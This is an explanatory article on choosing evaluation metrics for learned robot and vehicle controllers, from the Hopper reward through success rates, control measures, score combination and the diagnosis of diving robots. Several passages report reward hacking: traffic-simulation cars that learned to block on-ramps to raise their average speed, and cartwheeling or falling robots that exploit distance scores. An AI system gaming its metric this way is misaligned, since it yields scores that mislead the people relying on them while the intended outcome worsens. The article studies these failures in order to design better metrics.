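# Choosing evaluation metrics that match intended behaviour in learned control systems

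## Controllers, rewards and metrics

A learned control system is a real or simulated machine that moves according to a rule found by an algorithm, usually through trial and error. People judge the rule by an evaluation metric, a number computed from what the machine does, so the choice of metric determines which behaviour counts as good. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures and scored each one on its average ground velocity over ten seconds, which is equivalent to scoring the distance it covered. He hoped they would walk, but Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

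### The Hopper

The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, can illustrate most of the vocabulary for discussing such cases. Researchers have tested control methods on it since at least 2011. Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym library of simulated tasks, includes the current version and documents it on its *Hopper* page. The robot has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, joined in that order by three hinges, and the task is to hop to the right by applying torque at the hinges.

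The controller, which the learning literature calls a policy, maps the Hopper's observations to its next action. At each 0.008-second step, it receives eleven numbers, covering the torso's height, the angles of the body parts and the velocities, and returns three torques between −1 and 1. By default, the eleven numbers leave out the horizontal position, so the controller receives the Hopper's speed but not how far it has travelled.

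An episode is one run from a starting pose, and a trajectory is the record of its states and actions. The horizon, the longest an episode may last, is 1000 steps, or eight seconds. Many episodes end sooner, which is called early termination. The simulator marks the Hopper as "unhealthy" and stops the run if the torso, which starts at a height of 1.25 metres, sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way.

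At every step the simulator also issues a reward, which has three parts:

- a bonus of 1 point for being healthy, which in practice means upright;
- the forward velocity in metres per second;
- a deduction for effort, equal to 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques.

The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode. With the default weights, all three torques at full strength subtract 0.003 points a step, so a Hopper that applies full torque for the whole eight seconds loses 3 points from a return that may run into the thousands. Forward movement earns 125 points per metre, whatever the speed. Staying upright to the horizon earns 1000 points, as much as eight metres of travel. Much of this bonus's effect comes from early termination, because a fall loses all the reward the remaining steps would have brought. If episodes had a fixed length, a flat point per step would add the same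 1000 to every run and change no comparison.

### From one run to a ranking

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use two functions to get from runs to controllers. The first, G, scores a trajectory τ. When the score is the return, G is the sum of the step rewards R, each of which depends on a state, the action taken there and the state that follows:

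G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The second, J, scores a controller π, and is the expected value of G over the trajectories that the controller produces:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

J is an expectation because G varies randomly between runs. Gymnasium shifts the Hopper's starting pose by a small random amount, and many controllers choose their actions partly at random. We cannot observe J directly, but we can run the controller many times and take the mean of G, which is an unbiased estimate of J.

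G need not be a sum of step rewards and can instead be a score for the run as a whole. In *Genetic Algorithms for Evolution of QWOP Gaits*, Jones, Al-Saad and Vavishta (2023) scored runs of a browser game in which four keys work a sprinter's leg muscles. Each run's score was its distance in metres, plus its average speed in metres per minute if it reached ten metres. A run of a hundred metres in two minutes would score 150.

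For the purpose of choosing a controller, J does nothing except rank. If J is higher for one controller than for another, the first is better according to J, and the size of the numbers adds nothing to the choice. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, accordingly call two reward functions equivalent on a set of policies if they put that set in the same order. Four imaginary Hoppers, scored with Gymnasium's default weights and without the tiny deduction for effort, show what hangs on the words "on a set":

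| Controller | Time upright | Distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 8 s | 0 m | 1000 |
| Hops at 2 m/s, falls after 3 s | 3 s | 6 m | 1125 |
| Hops at 3 m/s, falls after 3 s | 3 s | 9 m | 1500 |
| Hops at 1 m/s until the horizon | 8 s | 8 m | 2000 |

Distance and return rank three of the four Hopper controllers in the same order, so either metric would work for choosing among those three. The fourth, which moves at 3 m/s, ranks first by distance, but the steady hopper ranks first by return. When changing only the metric changes which controller wins, the result is called a rank reversal.

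Doubling every value of J, or adding 500 to it, does not change how it ranks controllers, but a nonlinear rescaling of G can, because J is an average of G over runs. Suppose one controller travels 8 metres in every run, and another travels 14 metres in half its runs and 0 metres in the rest. The first has the higher mean distance (8 against 7), but the second has the higher mean squared distance (98 against 64). Distance and squared distance rank any two single runs the same way, so a metric that ranks individual trajectories correctly can still rank controllers wrongly.

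Other fields use different names for the same objects, and Knox and colleagues give a translation. Researchers in control theory and motion planning use cost, which is the return with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Utility theorists call G a utility. In evolutionary computation, the field that produced Sims's creatures and the QWOP runners, a controller's score is its fitness, which may simply be the mean over however many runs the experimenter could do. Lehman and colleagues describe a fitness function as a metric that reflects the researcher's goal for what should evolve, and this description also fits returns, costs and utilities fairly well.

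### Training, acceptance and comparison

People use numbers like G and J to guide a controller's training, to decide whether a finished controller is good enough to use, and to compare learning algorithms. Much confusion comes from treating these three uses as one.

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, tested eight algorithms on 31 tasks, including an early version of Hopper, and used different measures for training, tuning and comparison. They trained the algorithms to maximise a discounted return, in which each reward is weighted 1 per cent less than the one a step before. At that rate, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps 37 per cent of its original value, and one at the end of their 500-step horizon keeps less than 1 per cent. To choose settings for most of the algorithms, they used the mean return minus its standard deviation,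 which penalises settings that make performance vary widely. To compare the algorithms, they averaged the undiscounted return over every trajectory collected during training, including the earliest.

TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the controller, scored 1183 on the Hopper by that third number, and REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, scored 714. Both scores are averages over five seeds, where a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run. Each score combines how fast an algorithm learns with how well its controllers end up, so it is not the score of any finished controller. An algorithm that soon reaches a mediocre gait could outrank one that reaches a good gait late. This may be exactly what a researcher with limited computing time wants to know, but it is little help to someone who will use only the final controller.

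Accepting or rejecting a single controller requires a threshold as well as a ranking, and someone has to work out which behaviours would pass it. Gymnasium lists a "reward threshold" of 3800 for the Hopper without explaining the figure. The upright bonus supplies at most 1000 of those points, so a Hopper that lasts the full eight seconds must average 2.8 metres per second, covering about 22 metres, to earn the rest. But a Hopper that averaged 3.4 metres per second and fell after seven seconds would also pass. If falling matters, the acceptance test has to check for it separately. A score also may not show how a controller failed. When Duan and colleagues looked at the final controllers from REINFORCE, they saw that the controllers tended to jump forward and fall over.

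When the aim is to compare algorithms, the controller itself hardly matters. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) contrasts an engineer, who tunes an algorithm in a simulator of her own robot to get a controller for it, with a researcher, who uses a benchmark score to estimate how an algorithm would do on other problems. The paper therefore asks that an algorithm which does well on a benchmark should also do well on other tasks with similar objectives. The two common versions of the Hopper fail to meet this requirement.

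A quantity can be useful for training a controller but poor for evaluating it. Training rewards often include hints about how to behave. In the driving research that Knox and colleagues reviewed, some reward functions rewarded the car for keeping near the centre of its lane. Such a hint may speed up learning, but it is a weak measure of whether the journey went well, since a good driver sometimes has to leave the centre of the lane.

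### What makes a metric valid

The intended behaviour is what the designers and the people affected want the controller to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A metric is valid if it ranks the behaviours the controller can produce by how well they match the intended behaviour. Only the ranking has to be right, because choosing between controllers requires nothing else.

Skalse and colleagues give a toy example in which a metric with one omission is harmless but a metric with two is not. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A metric that counts only the attic and the bedroom misses some distinctions, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A metric that counts only the attic gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. Skalse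 and colleagues call a pair of reward functions "hackable" when the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

They then prove that the condition is very hard to avoid. Over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions avoid outright disagreement only if they are equivalent or if one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because J weights rewards by how often the controller visits each situation, and random choices let those weights vary smoothly. If two metrics trade off distance and effort, for example, at even slightly different rates, they will rank some pair of controllers in opposite orders. The result does not hold over a finite set of policies, where useful pairs of reward functions without outright disagreement always exist. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls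 the definition particularly strict, and obtains a guarantee by applying it to just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy under the repaired reward.

A claim that a metric is valid means little unless it specifies for which behaviours. Designers can check a metric against the ordinary behaviours they have in mind, but it may fail on the behaviours a controller learns by maximising it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars share a road network with human drivers, and the aim is to reduce the total commuting time of all vehicles. When the automated cars follow a standard model of human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while vehicles on the ramps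 stood still. The true score, which is commuting time with a minus sign, fell from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands). Cars trained on commuting time itself reached −0.93.

Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so no amount of data on ordinary driving would have exposed the fault. An optimiser moves towards whatever scores highly, including behaviour that the metric overrates. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other settings, including a simulation of insulin dosing. In each, the metric correlated with the aim under ordinary behaviour, but optimising the metric produced worse results on the aim than before. Earlier researchers had used most of these settings to demonstrate the problem, so the results establish the mechanism but provide little evidence of how common it is. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made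 faulty rewards led to this kind of failure in five of nine settings.

As algorithms improve, controllers can also produce a wider range of behaviours. Skalse and colleagues give the example of the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged relative of the Hopper. Many researchers had trained controllers on it before better optimisation found a cartwheel that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. A metric that worked with earlier algorithms may fail with a stronger one, even if the task hasn't changed.

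Restricting the controller reduces how accurate the metric needs to be. Laidlaw and colleagues again trained the cars on average speed, but added a penalty for straying from the situations and actions that occur in ordinary driving. The true score rose to −1.15, better than that of the human-like driving the cars started from. Average speed was an adequate metric as long as the penalty kept the cars close to ordinary driving.

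## Stating the intended behaviour and choosing what to measure

Nobody can check a metric against an intention that exists only in a designer's head. Choosing a metric therefore starts with a written account of what the controller should bring about, and the formulas come later. A workable order is:

1. List the outcomes wanted and the harms to avoid.
2. Name the people whose interests count.
3. Turn each outcome and harm into a quantity that someone can measure.
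4. Fix where on the body, over what period and from what starting conditions to measure it.
5. Decide whether to combine the quantities into one score, and if so how.

Trouble at a late step often sends the designer back to an earlier one.

### From wishes to quantities

A first list of objectives tends to mix ends with means. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) separate the two by asking why each item matters, then asking the same about each answer, until only basic objectives remain. In their driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" matter because they save time, so "minimise time" replaces both. Tolls and fuel reduce to cost, "drive safely" becomes fewer collisions, and "drive smoothly" becomes less discomfort for passengers. These substitutions can change which behaviour scores best. For example, a two-hour detour on empty roads avoids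 all traffic but does badly on trip time.

Designers can easily leave out harms, partly because these often fall on people who have no part in the design. Time, cost and comfort matter mainly to the passenger. Collisions also matter to pedestrians, but nothing on the list covers a car that delays the traffic behind it. According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), reward design is difficult when several agents have different goals, or when people disagree about what counts as good behaviour. Both are true of a public road. No formula will settle these disagreements, so the designers have to ask the people affected, or decide for them and say whose interests they counted.

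Each item then needs a measure. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) lists five desirable properties: a measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. A direct measure describes the outcome itself, and an operational one is practical to obtain. These two properties often conflict. Shi and Knox measure time in seconds and cost in dollars, which raises no difficulty. For collisions, they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which a car can easily record. But hard braking that prevents a collision also produces a high peak, while a slow scrape along a parked car produces a low one. A count of collisions is more direct, but collisions are rare, so a usable count requires far more driving.

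Shi and Knox offer remedies for three common problems. If no measure exists for an objective, they split it into more concrete parts. If the measure is unavailable during training, they use something earlier in the chain of causes. If a controller could exploit the measure, they add others, so that scoring well on all of them requires roughly the intended behaviour. This last remedy works only if the measures have different weaknesses, whereas peak acceleration and jerk, for example, would both miss the slow scrape.

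Even a familiar quantity is incomplete as a metric until someone specifies how to measure it. The distance a robot has covered depends on which part of its body is tracked, especially if it is falling over. Energy use has to be measured relative to something, such as time or distance. A walker that draws 400 watts at 1.6 metres per second uses more energy per second than one that draws 250 watts at 1 metre per second, but both use 250 joules per metre.

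Starting conditions can matter more than the difference between controllers. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) had two controllers fold a T-shirt from the same five starting arrangements. The controllers succeeded in 72 and 80 per cent of runs. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so testing each controller from a different mix of arrangements could have produced a large but meaningless gap. The researchers therefore matched the starts by laying a reference image over the camera view. This also helped them notice a change in the lab when, after a reorganisation, one controller failed all eight runs from arrangements where it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20.

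### Measuring outcomes rather than means

In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox's advice is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". He notes that two standard textbooks, by Russell and Norvig and by Sutton and Barto, give similar advice. One reason is that a controller rewarded for the means can repeat them forever without achieving the outcome. Suppose a robot on a grid gets a point for every step towards a goal and nothing for other steps. It can collect unlimited points by repeatedly stepping away and back. If it instead loses a point for every step until it arrives, its return is the negative of the time taken, so it gets the highest return by arriving as quickly as possible.

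Even so, driving researchers often reward the means to an outcome. Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 included hints like the lane-centring reward. The reviewers analysed eight of these in full, and three of the eight also reported their results as accumulated reward, so the hints affected the evaluation too. Knox recommends first writing a reward function without hints, then putting any hints in a separate function, so that researchers can plot both totals and see when they diverge.

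The distinction between outcomes and means is not always clear. Shi and Knox let a designer drop an outcome from the reward if the reward already covers all of its causes, since the causes may be easier to measure. But this moves the metric back towards means, and if the designer has overlooked a cause, the controller can do well on everything measured while the outcome gets worse.

Legged robots provide a good test of the advice because their designers commonly score them on velocity tracking, which measures how closely the robot's body matches a velocity commanded by an operator or a planning program. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, argued that this restricts what the robot can learn. A robot must be free to change speed before and after jumping a gap, and it may need to slow down or stop in a dangerous spot,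 but velocity tracking counts these changes as errors.

In an invented example, two robots are commanded to move at 1 metre per second for 1.5 seconds. The first moves at 0.5 metres per second for a second, then leaps at 2 metres per second for half a second. It covers exactly the intended 1.5 metres, with a mean squared velocity error of 0.5. The second moves at a constant 0.5 metres per second and covers only half the distance, but its error is 0.25, so it ranks first on velocity tracking.

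Rudin and colleagues instead gave a simulated four-legged robot a target between 1 and 5 metres away and six seconds to get there. The task reward depended on the distance d to the target, in proportion to 1/(1 + d²), and the robot received it only during the last second. Penalties for torque, collisions and abrupt movements applied throughout, but the path, speed and gait were up to the robot. For comparison, the researchers trained other controllers on velocity tracking, and others on the same distance reward paid at every step. They then looked for the hardest terrain that each could cross in at least 95 per cent of attempts:

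| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Position, scored throughout | Position, scored at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of gap | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Depth of pit | 0.1 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |
| Height of stair | 0.22 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Angle of slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |

The test favoured velocity tracking, because controllers trained that way passed if they walked more than 4 metres, even if they crashed afterwards, while the others had to finish within half a metre of a target 5 metres away without crashing. Velocity tracking produced a trot, which keeps the body's speed nearly constant, while final-position scoring produced an uneven three-phase gait that needed less torque per metre at low speeds. A real robot trained with final-position scoring jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed a 0.55-metre box. The researchers did not use the real robot to test controllers scored throughout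 the run, because rewarding every step favours arriving as fast as possible, and the resulting motions could have damaged the robot.

Scoring the outcome also caused problems. When the scoring period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. Discounting encouraged the robot to postpone effort, so it waited and then ran, until the researchers penalised standing still far from the target. They also rewarded movement in the right direction early in training, and removed this reward once the task reward reached half its maximum. Some training runs failed outright when only the random seed changed. The trained robot walked in only one direction relative to its body and turned round instead of walking backwards, but measuring arrival at a single target did not reveal this limitation. Velocity tracking is still the right metric when the user wants a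 steady speed.

### Success rates, graded progress and quality of motion

In robot manipulation, the usual outcome measure is the success rate, the percentage of runs that succeed. This measure is easy to understand, but observers can disagree about whether a run succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and then put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. They therefore recommend writing detailed criteria before the trials. The designer of the behaviour should write the criteria and somebody else should judge the runs, because this exposes gaps in the wording. The evaluator should also alternate between controllers without knowing which one is running.

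They also recommend a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about parts of the task. In one task, a two-armed robot picks up two spatulas, flips a pancake and lifts it onto a plate. One controller completed the task in only 4 of 23 runs (17 per cent), but it flipped the pancake in all 23 and lifted it in 5, so almost all of its failures were in the lifting. This is useful to someone improving the controller but less relevant to someone deciding whether to use it, since a run that flips the pancake without getting it onto the plate still fails the task.

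A computer can check such conditions if sensors provide the necessary data. Kress-Gazit and colleagues propose using signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how measurements change over time. It gives both a yes-or-no result and a "robustness" value, the margin by which a run keeps or breaks the rule. In a task where a robot arm pushes a bowl across a table, they preferred that the hand stay clear of the table, so they required it to be above a set height whenever it was touching something. A robot that never touches anything keeps this rule. Because the contact sensor used much larger numbers than the height measurement, runs without contact had margins of about 80, while runs with contact had margins near 0. The controller that missed the bowl most often, nine times, therefore had many of the highest robustness values. A rule about how to push needs to be paired with one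 that requires the robot to eventually push.

Success rates also don't distinguish between successful runs. In the bowl task, the researchers measured smoothness with SPARC, a number computed from the hand's speed over time, where more negative values mean less smooth motion. Two successful runs by the same controller scored −2.72 and −11.13. In the smoother run, the arm went almost straight to the bowl and finished in 4 seconds, while in the other it wavered above the bowl and took 15 seconds.

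Two controllers can also fail in different ways at nearly the same rate. When the task was to put an energy bar on a tray, one controller succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the other in 14, too close to say which was better. The first usually failed by missing or dropping the bar. The second moved more smoothly and picked up the bar every time, but sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Which controller is preferable depends on whether a dropped object or a misplaced one causes more trouble.

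In *FRAME*, Wagh and Rudrasamudram (2026) built a software library of more than 15 such measures and found that controllers with similar success rates can differ in smoothness, and vice versa. On PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, they compared controllers that had learned from demonstrations. Diffusion Policy, working from images, succeeded in 66.0 per cent of runs and VQ-BeT in 63.7 per cent, a gap smaller than the spread of either result. VQ-BeT's motion was about a quarter rougher, with a roughness score of 2.90 against 2.34. On a real arm, SmolVLA and π0 moved about equally smoothly (scores of 0.59 and 0.58), but SmolVLA succeeded in half its runs and π0 in none. Wagh and Rudrasamudram suggest that π0 approached the object correctly and then missed the grasp. Each controller had ten runs, so they offer this as an observation, not a benchmark result.

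Their roughness score shows why quality of motion cannot stand alone. If pᵢ is the position at sample i, and there are L samples, the score is the average change between one small movement and the next:

PS = (1/(L − 2)) Σ ‖(pᵢ₊₂ − pᵢ₊₁) − (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)‖

An arm that never moves gets a perfect score of zero, and slowing down generally improves the score. Wagh and Rudrasamudram also argue that smoothness can reveal progress during training while the success rate is not improving. Their evidence for this is thin. In a single training run, success stayed at 2 per cent between 6,000 and 10,000 steps while roughness fell from 0.25 to 0.24, but the path became longer.

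One safeguard is to compare smoothness only among successful runs, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues did with the energy bar. This prevents a motionless robot from scoring best, but it can make a controller that succeeds only from easy starting positions look better than it is, because its failed runs from harder positions are excluded.

### What control engineers measure

Control engineers had a detailed vocabulary for quality of motion long before controllers were learned from data. They typically command a sudden change, such as a new heading for a vehicle, and measure the response. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, applied these measures to learned controllers:

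- Rise time is how long the output takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the commanded value.
- Overshoot is how far it goes past that value, as a percentage.
- Settling time is how long it takes to come within 2 per cent of its final value and stay there.
- Effort is the size of the control signal, ignoring its sign, added up over the run.
- Gain margin is how much stronger the controller's response could become before the system turned unstable, and delay margin is how much extra delay the system could tolerate.

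The researchers trained four learning algorithms on the same cost, a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control signals. They also computed a classical controller, LQI, from a mathematical model of the system and the same cost. On a simulated chemical reactor, they obtained these results:

| Controller | Rise time | Overshoot | Settling time | Effort | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
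| LQI | 3.9 s | 0% | 7.7 s | 39.9 | 40 dB |
| DDPG | 2.3 s | 0% | 6.1 s | 41.7 | 2.1 dB |
| TD3 | 1.7 s | 0.1% | 3.3 s | 42.3 | 2.5 dB |
| PPO | 0.9 s | 12.6% | 5.5 s | 43.4 | 1.9 dB |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.6 s | 34.5% | 8.1 s | 44.4 | 1.8 dB |

TD-MPC2 rose fastest but took longest to settle, because it overshot by a third. LQI used the least effort and had by far the largest gain margin. TD3 settled first, but its gain margin of 2.5 dB means that strengthening its response by about a third would make the system unstable. The controllers behaved differently even though they shared a cost during training, and someone who looked only at that cost would not know which of them overshot.

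A controller with large stability margins can also become unstable. On a simulated underwater vehicle, LQI again had the largest margins under normal conditions. Agyei and colleagues then limited how far and how fast the rudder could move, and added disturbances and effects missing from the original model. LQI went into growing oscillations, while the four learned controllers remained stable. Engineers usually calculate margins from a linear model, which does not include rudder limits.

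For systems such as fluid flows, *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Partial Differential Equations* (Botteghi, Tomasetto and Manzoni, 2026) also recommends reporting how well a controller copes with new conditions and how much computing it needs while running. A controller that tracks its target perfectly is of little use if it cannot compute the next action in time.

### Combining the quantities

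Two imaginary walking controllers, Quick and Steady, illustrate the options. Over 100 runs, Quick averages 1.6 metres per second, falls 10 times and draws 400 watts. Steady averages 1 metre per second, falls twice and draws 250 watts.

Adding or multiplying these figures requires a common scale. Let speed be a fraction of 2 metres per second (0.8 for Quick and 0.5 for Steady), safety the share of runs without a fall (0.90 and 0.98), and economy the unused fraction of a 500-watt limit (0.2 and 0.5). Four ways of combining them give:

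| Method | Quick | Steady | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: 0.5 speed, 0.3 safety, 0.2 economy | 0.710 | 0.644 | Quick |
| Product of the three | 0.144 | 0.245 | Steady |
| Gate: at most 5 falls, then highest speed | fails | passes | Steady |
| Strict priority: fewest falls, then speed, then power | 10 falls | 2 falls | Steady |

A weighted sum lets a controller trade any quantity for any other at a fixed rate. With these weights, an extra 0.1 metres per second adds 0.025 to the score and an extra fall per hundred runs subtracts 0.003, so the gain in speed offsets eight more falls per hundred runs. Few designers would accept that rate if it were put to them this way. With equal weights the result reverses, and Steady scores 0.66 to Quick's 0.63. Knox gives a starker case, in which a car earns a point for each of four stretches of road and loses one for crashing. A car that covers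 all four stretches and crashes therefore scores 3, while a car that stays parked scores 0.

A product trades factors off in proportion, so doubling one makes up for halving another. If any factor is zero, the whole score is zero, so a robot that stands still gets no credit for being safe and economical. Some driving benchmarks similarly multiply the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. In the walking example, Steady wins mainly on economy, where it scores two and a half times as much as Quick, compared with only 9 per cent more on safety. The result also depends on where the economy scale starts. If the power limit were 1000 watts, Quick would score 0.6 on economy and Steady 0.75, and Quick would win overall by 0.432 to 0.368.

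A pass-or-fail gate rules out some trades completely. With a limit of five falls, Quick fails however fast it runs. Up to that limit, however, falls don't affect the ranking, so Steady could go from two falls to five and still rank higher if it became even slightly faster. The result therefore depends heavily on the limit. If it were ten falls, Quick would pass and win. Chance can also decide whether a controller near the limit passes, so the number of runs matters.

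Under strict priority, a controller can never trade a more important quantity for a less important one. The designer compares falls first and considers speed only if there is a tie. But a robot that stands still and never falls would then beat both Quick and Steady. Measured values also seldom tie exactly, so speed and power might never affect the ranking. Treating anything from zero to five falls as a tie would make speed count, but falls within that range would again carry no penalty.

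A different measure can sometimes remove the conflict between saving effort and following the command. Under velocity tracking, the two compete at every step. Rudin and colleagues instead measured how accurately the robot arrived, so it could save effort along the way without losing accuracy. Although they used a sum, it therefore behaved much like a priority.

Shi and Knox favour a weighted sum, partly because people can read it and partly because designers can find the weights by answering questions. Each question asks which of two hypothetical results they prefer. Preferring Steady to Quick, for instance, means that the weights on speed, safety and economy (w₁, w₂ and w₃) must satisfy:

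0.08w₂ + 0.3w₃ > 0.3w₁

Every answer rules out part of the range of possible weights, and the method picks each question to rule out a large part of what remains. With n quantities, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than n. Each question leaves some acceptable weights whatever the answer, so the answers can never contradict one another, but a careless answer also goes unnoticed. The method also assumes that some set of weights fits. A designer who wants a firm limit on falls has to build it into one of the quantities, for example by scoring 1 for five falls or fewer and 0 for more. In 2019, *Using Logical Specifications of Objectives*, by Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues, had criticised weights as hard to interpret and too limited in what they can express, and had proposed stating the importance of objectives in logic instead.

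The designer can also leave the quantities separate. One controller then dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Neither Quick nor Steady dominates the other, so someone has to choose between them openly. Wagh and Rudrasamudram used this approach to compare controllers on success rate and the time needed to compute an action. They discarded a controller called ACT, which was as quick as VQ-BeT but succeeded about half as often. By the same rule, the image-based Diffusion Policy should be discarded too, because a version that received the positions of key points instead of images was both quicker and more successful. But the image-based version bent its path more evenly, so it would no longer be dominated if curvature were added as a third measure. The designer's choice of measures therefore still affects which controllers are discarded, even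 though keeping them separate avoids choosing weights.

Some quantities belong outside the score because designers use them to find problems with it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a standing document in which designers record the goal, the measures they chose and why, and any known ways of exploiting those measures. They also list "oversight metrics", such as differences in performance between demographic groups, which they monitor but do not include in the reward. They have to explain why they left each one out and why it still needs monitoring.

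## When a distance metric rewards diving

Falling forward takes no skill, but it moves a robot in the direction that a distance metric rewards. Duan and colleagues gave their simulated robots the goal of moving forward as quickly as possible, and warned that a learning algorithm can get stuck early in training on either staying at the starting point or "diving forward slowly". Each behaviour is a local optimum, meaning that no small change to it improves the score, although a very different behaviour would score higher.

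Sometimes the robots were still diving at the end of training. REINFORCE tended to produce robots that jumped forward and fell over, which lowered its scores on tasks such as the Walker, a two-legged robot. Duan and colleagues thought this happened because the algorithm maximised short-term return instead of finding a stable gait. They also saw that a single update sometimes changed the controller a great deal, which may explain why it settled so early. Their Swimmer, a chain of three links in a fluid, is the easiest of their moving robots to train because it cannot fall over.

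Karl Sims's creatures, which toppled to gain speed, had a further advantage because evolution shaped their bodies as well as their controllers. A robot with a fixed body can gain roughly its own height in distance from one fall. If evolution doubles a creature's height, it roughly doubles that distance too.

### What a dive is worth

Suppose an evaluator measures a walking robot's progress by tracking a point 1.2 metres above its feet. If the robot stays rigid and falls forward with its feet in place, that point lands 1.2 metres ahead. The fall takes one second, and the robot then lies still. The alternative is a slow, steady gait of 0.2 metres per second.

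At 0.2 metres per second, the gait takes 6 seconds to match the dive's 1.2 metres. The dive therefore scores higher in a 5-second episode (1.2 metres to 1.0), and the gait scores higher in a 10-second episode (2.0 metres to 1.2). In general, a gait scores higher than the dive when the episode lasts longer than the height of the tracked point divided by the walking speed.

Dividing the distance by the time until the fall removes this crossover. The dive then scores 1.2 metres per second and the gait 0.2, so the dive scores higher at every horizon. Sims avoided this mistake by averaging velocity over the full ten seconds, whether or not a creature had fallen. The QWOP score described earlier adds speed only after ten metres, so a quick dive gains nothing from its speed.

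Over 10 seconds, the complete walk outscores the dive, but a robot early in training cannot yet complete the walk. If it takes one careful step of half a metre and then stops, it scores 0.5, less than half of what the dive scores. It would need three such steps to outscore the dive. An algorithm that keeps whichever behaviour scores higher will therefore drop the careful step and keep the dive.

An algorithm may still be able to progress from diving to walking by gradually lengthening the run before the fall, because adding a half-metre step before the dive raises the score to 1.7. But to take a second step, the robot has to catch itself, and its first attempts are likely to shorten the dive without producing a step.

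The same sum shows a fault in the metric. A robot that walks for nine seconds and dives in the tenth scores 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0, while one that walks for all ten seconds without falling scores 2.0.

### A wrong metric or a stuck learner

Someone who finds a robot diving instead of walking needs to know whether the metric scores the dive higher. If it does, a better learning algorithm will only find a better dive, so the metric has to change. If the metric already scores walking higher, the algorithm has failed to find the walk, and changing the metric may not fix that and could introduce another problem.

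Scoring a hand-made gait is the quickest way to tell whether the metric or the search is at fault. The designer scripts the joint movements, or takes a run from a conventional controller, and scores the result with the same code as the dive. In the example, the dive outscores the gait over a 5-second horizon, so the metric is at fault, but over 10 seconds the gait scores higher, so the search is at fault for not finding it.

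A slower gait of 0.1 metres per second would cover only 1.0 metre in 10 seconds and score lower than the dive. If the designer would prefer a slow walker to a diver, that is a fault in the metric, even though it ranks the faster gait correctly. Even when a gait outscores the dive, the metric may have other loopholes, so a walk that ends in a dive is worth scoring too.

The designer should also score both behaviours on the quantity that the algorithm maximises in training, which may not be the evaluation metric. Suppose the robot acts 50 times a second, and training discounts each reward by 1 per cent per step, as Duan and colleagues did. The dive's discounted distance is then about 0.95 metres, while the gait's is at most 0.4 metres, however long the episode lasts. An algorithm that produced a dive here would have worked correctly, even if the evaluators ranked the finished controllers by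 plain distance over 10 seconds. With fewer than about 18 actions a second, the same discount would favour the gait in a long enough episode.

If no hand-made gait is available, other training runs on the same reward can serve as the comparison. On the Walker, TRPO scored more than twice as much as REINFORCE, so the reward did rank some behaviour well above what REINFORCE had found. Comparing seeds provides similar evidence. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simple controllers by randomly changing their parameters and keeping what helped, using 100 seeds on each of six tasks. Around 70 per cent of runs succeeded on most tasks, but only 20 per cent did on the two-legged Walker. On some of the slower seeds, a simulated humanoid hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Only the seed differed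 between runs on the same task, so the search accounts for the differences in outcome.

When the search gets stuck, the training needs to change. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, describe experiments by Farzad Abdolhosseini in which robots with weaker motors got stuck more often, and below a certain strength failed to walk at all. They suggest starting training with strong motors and gradually weakening them, because strong motors also encourage unnatural movement.

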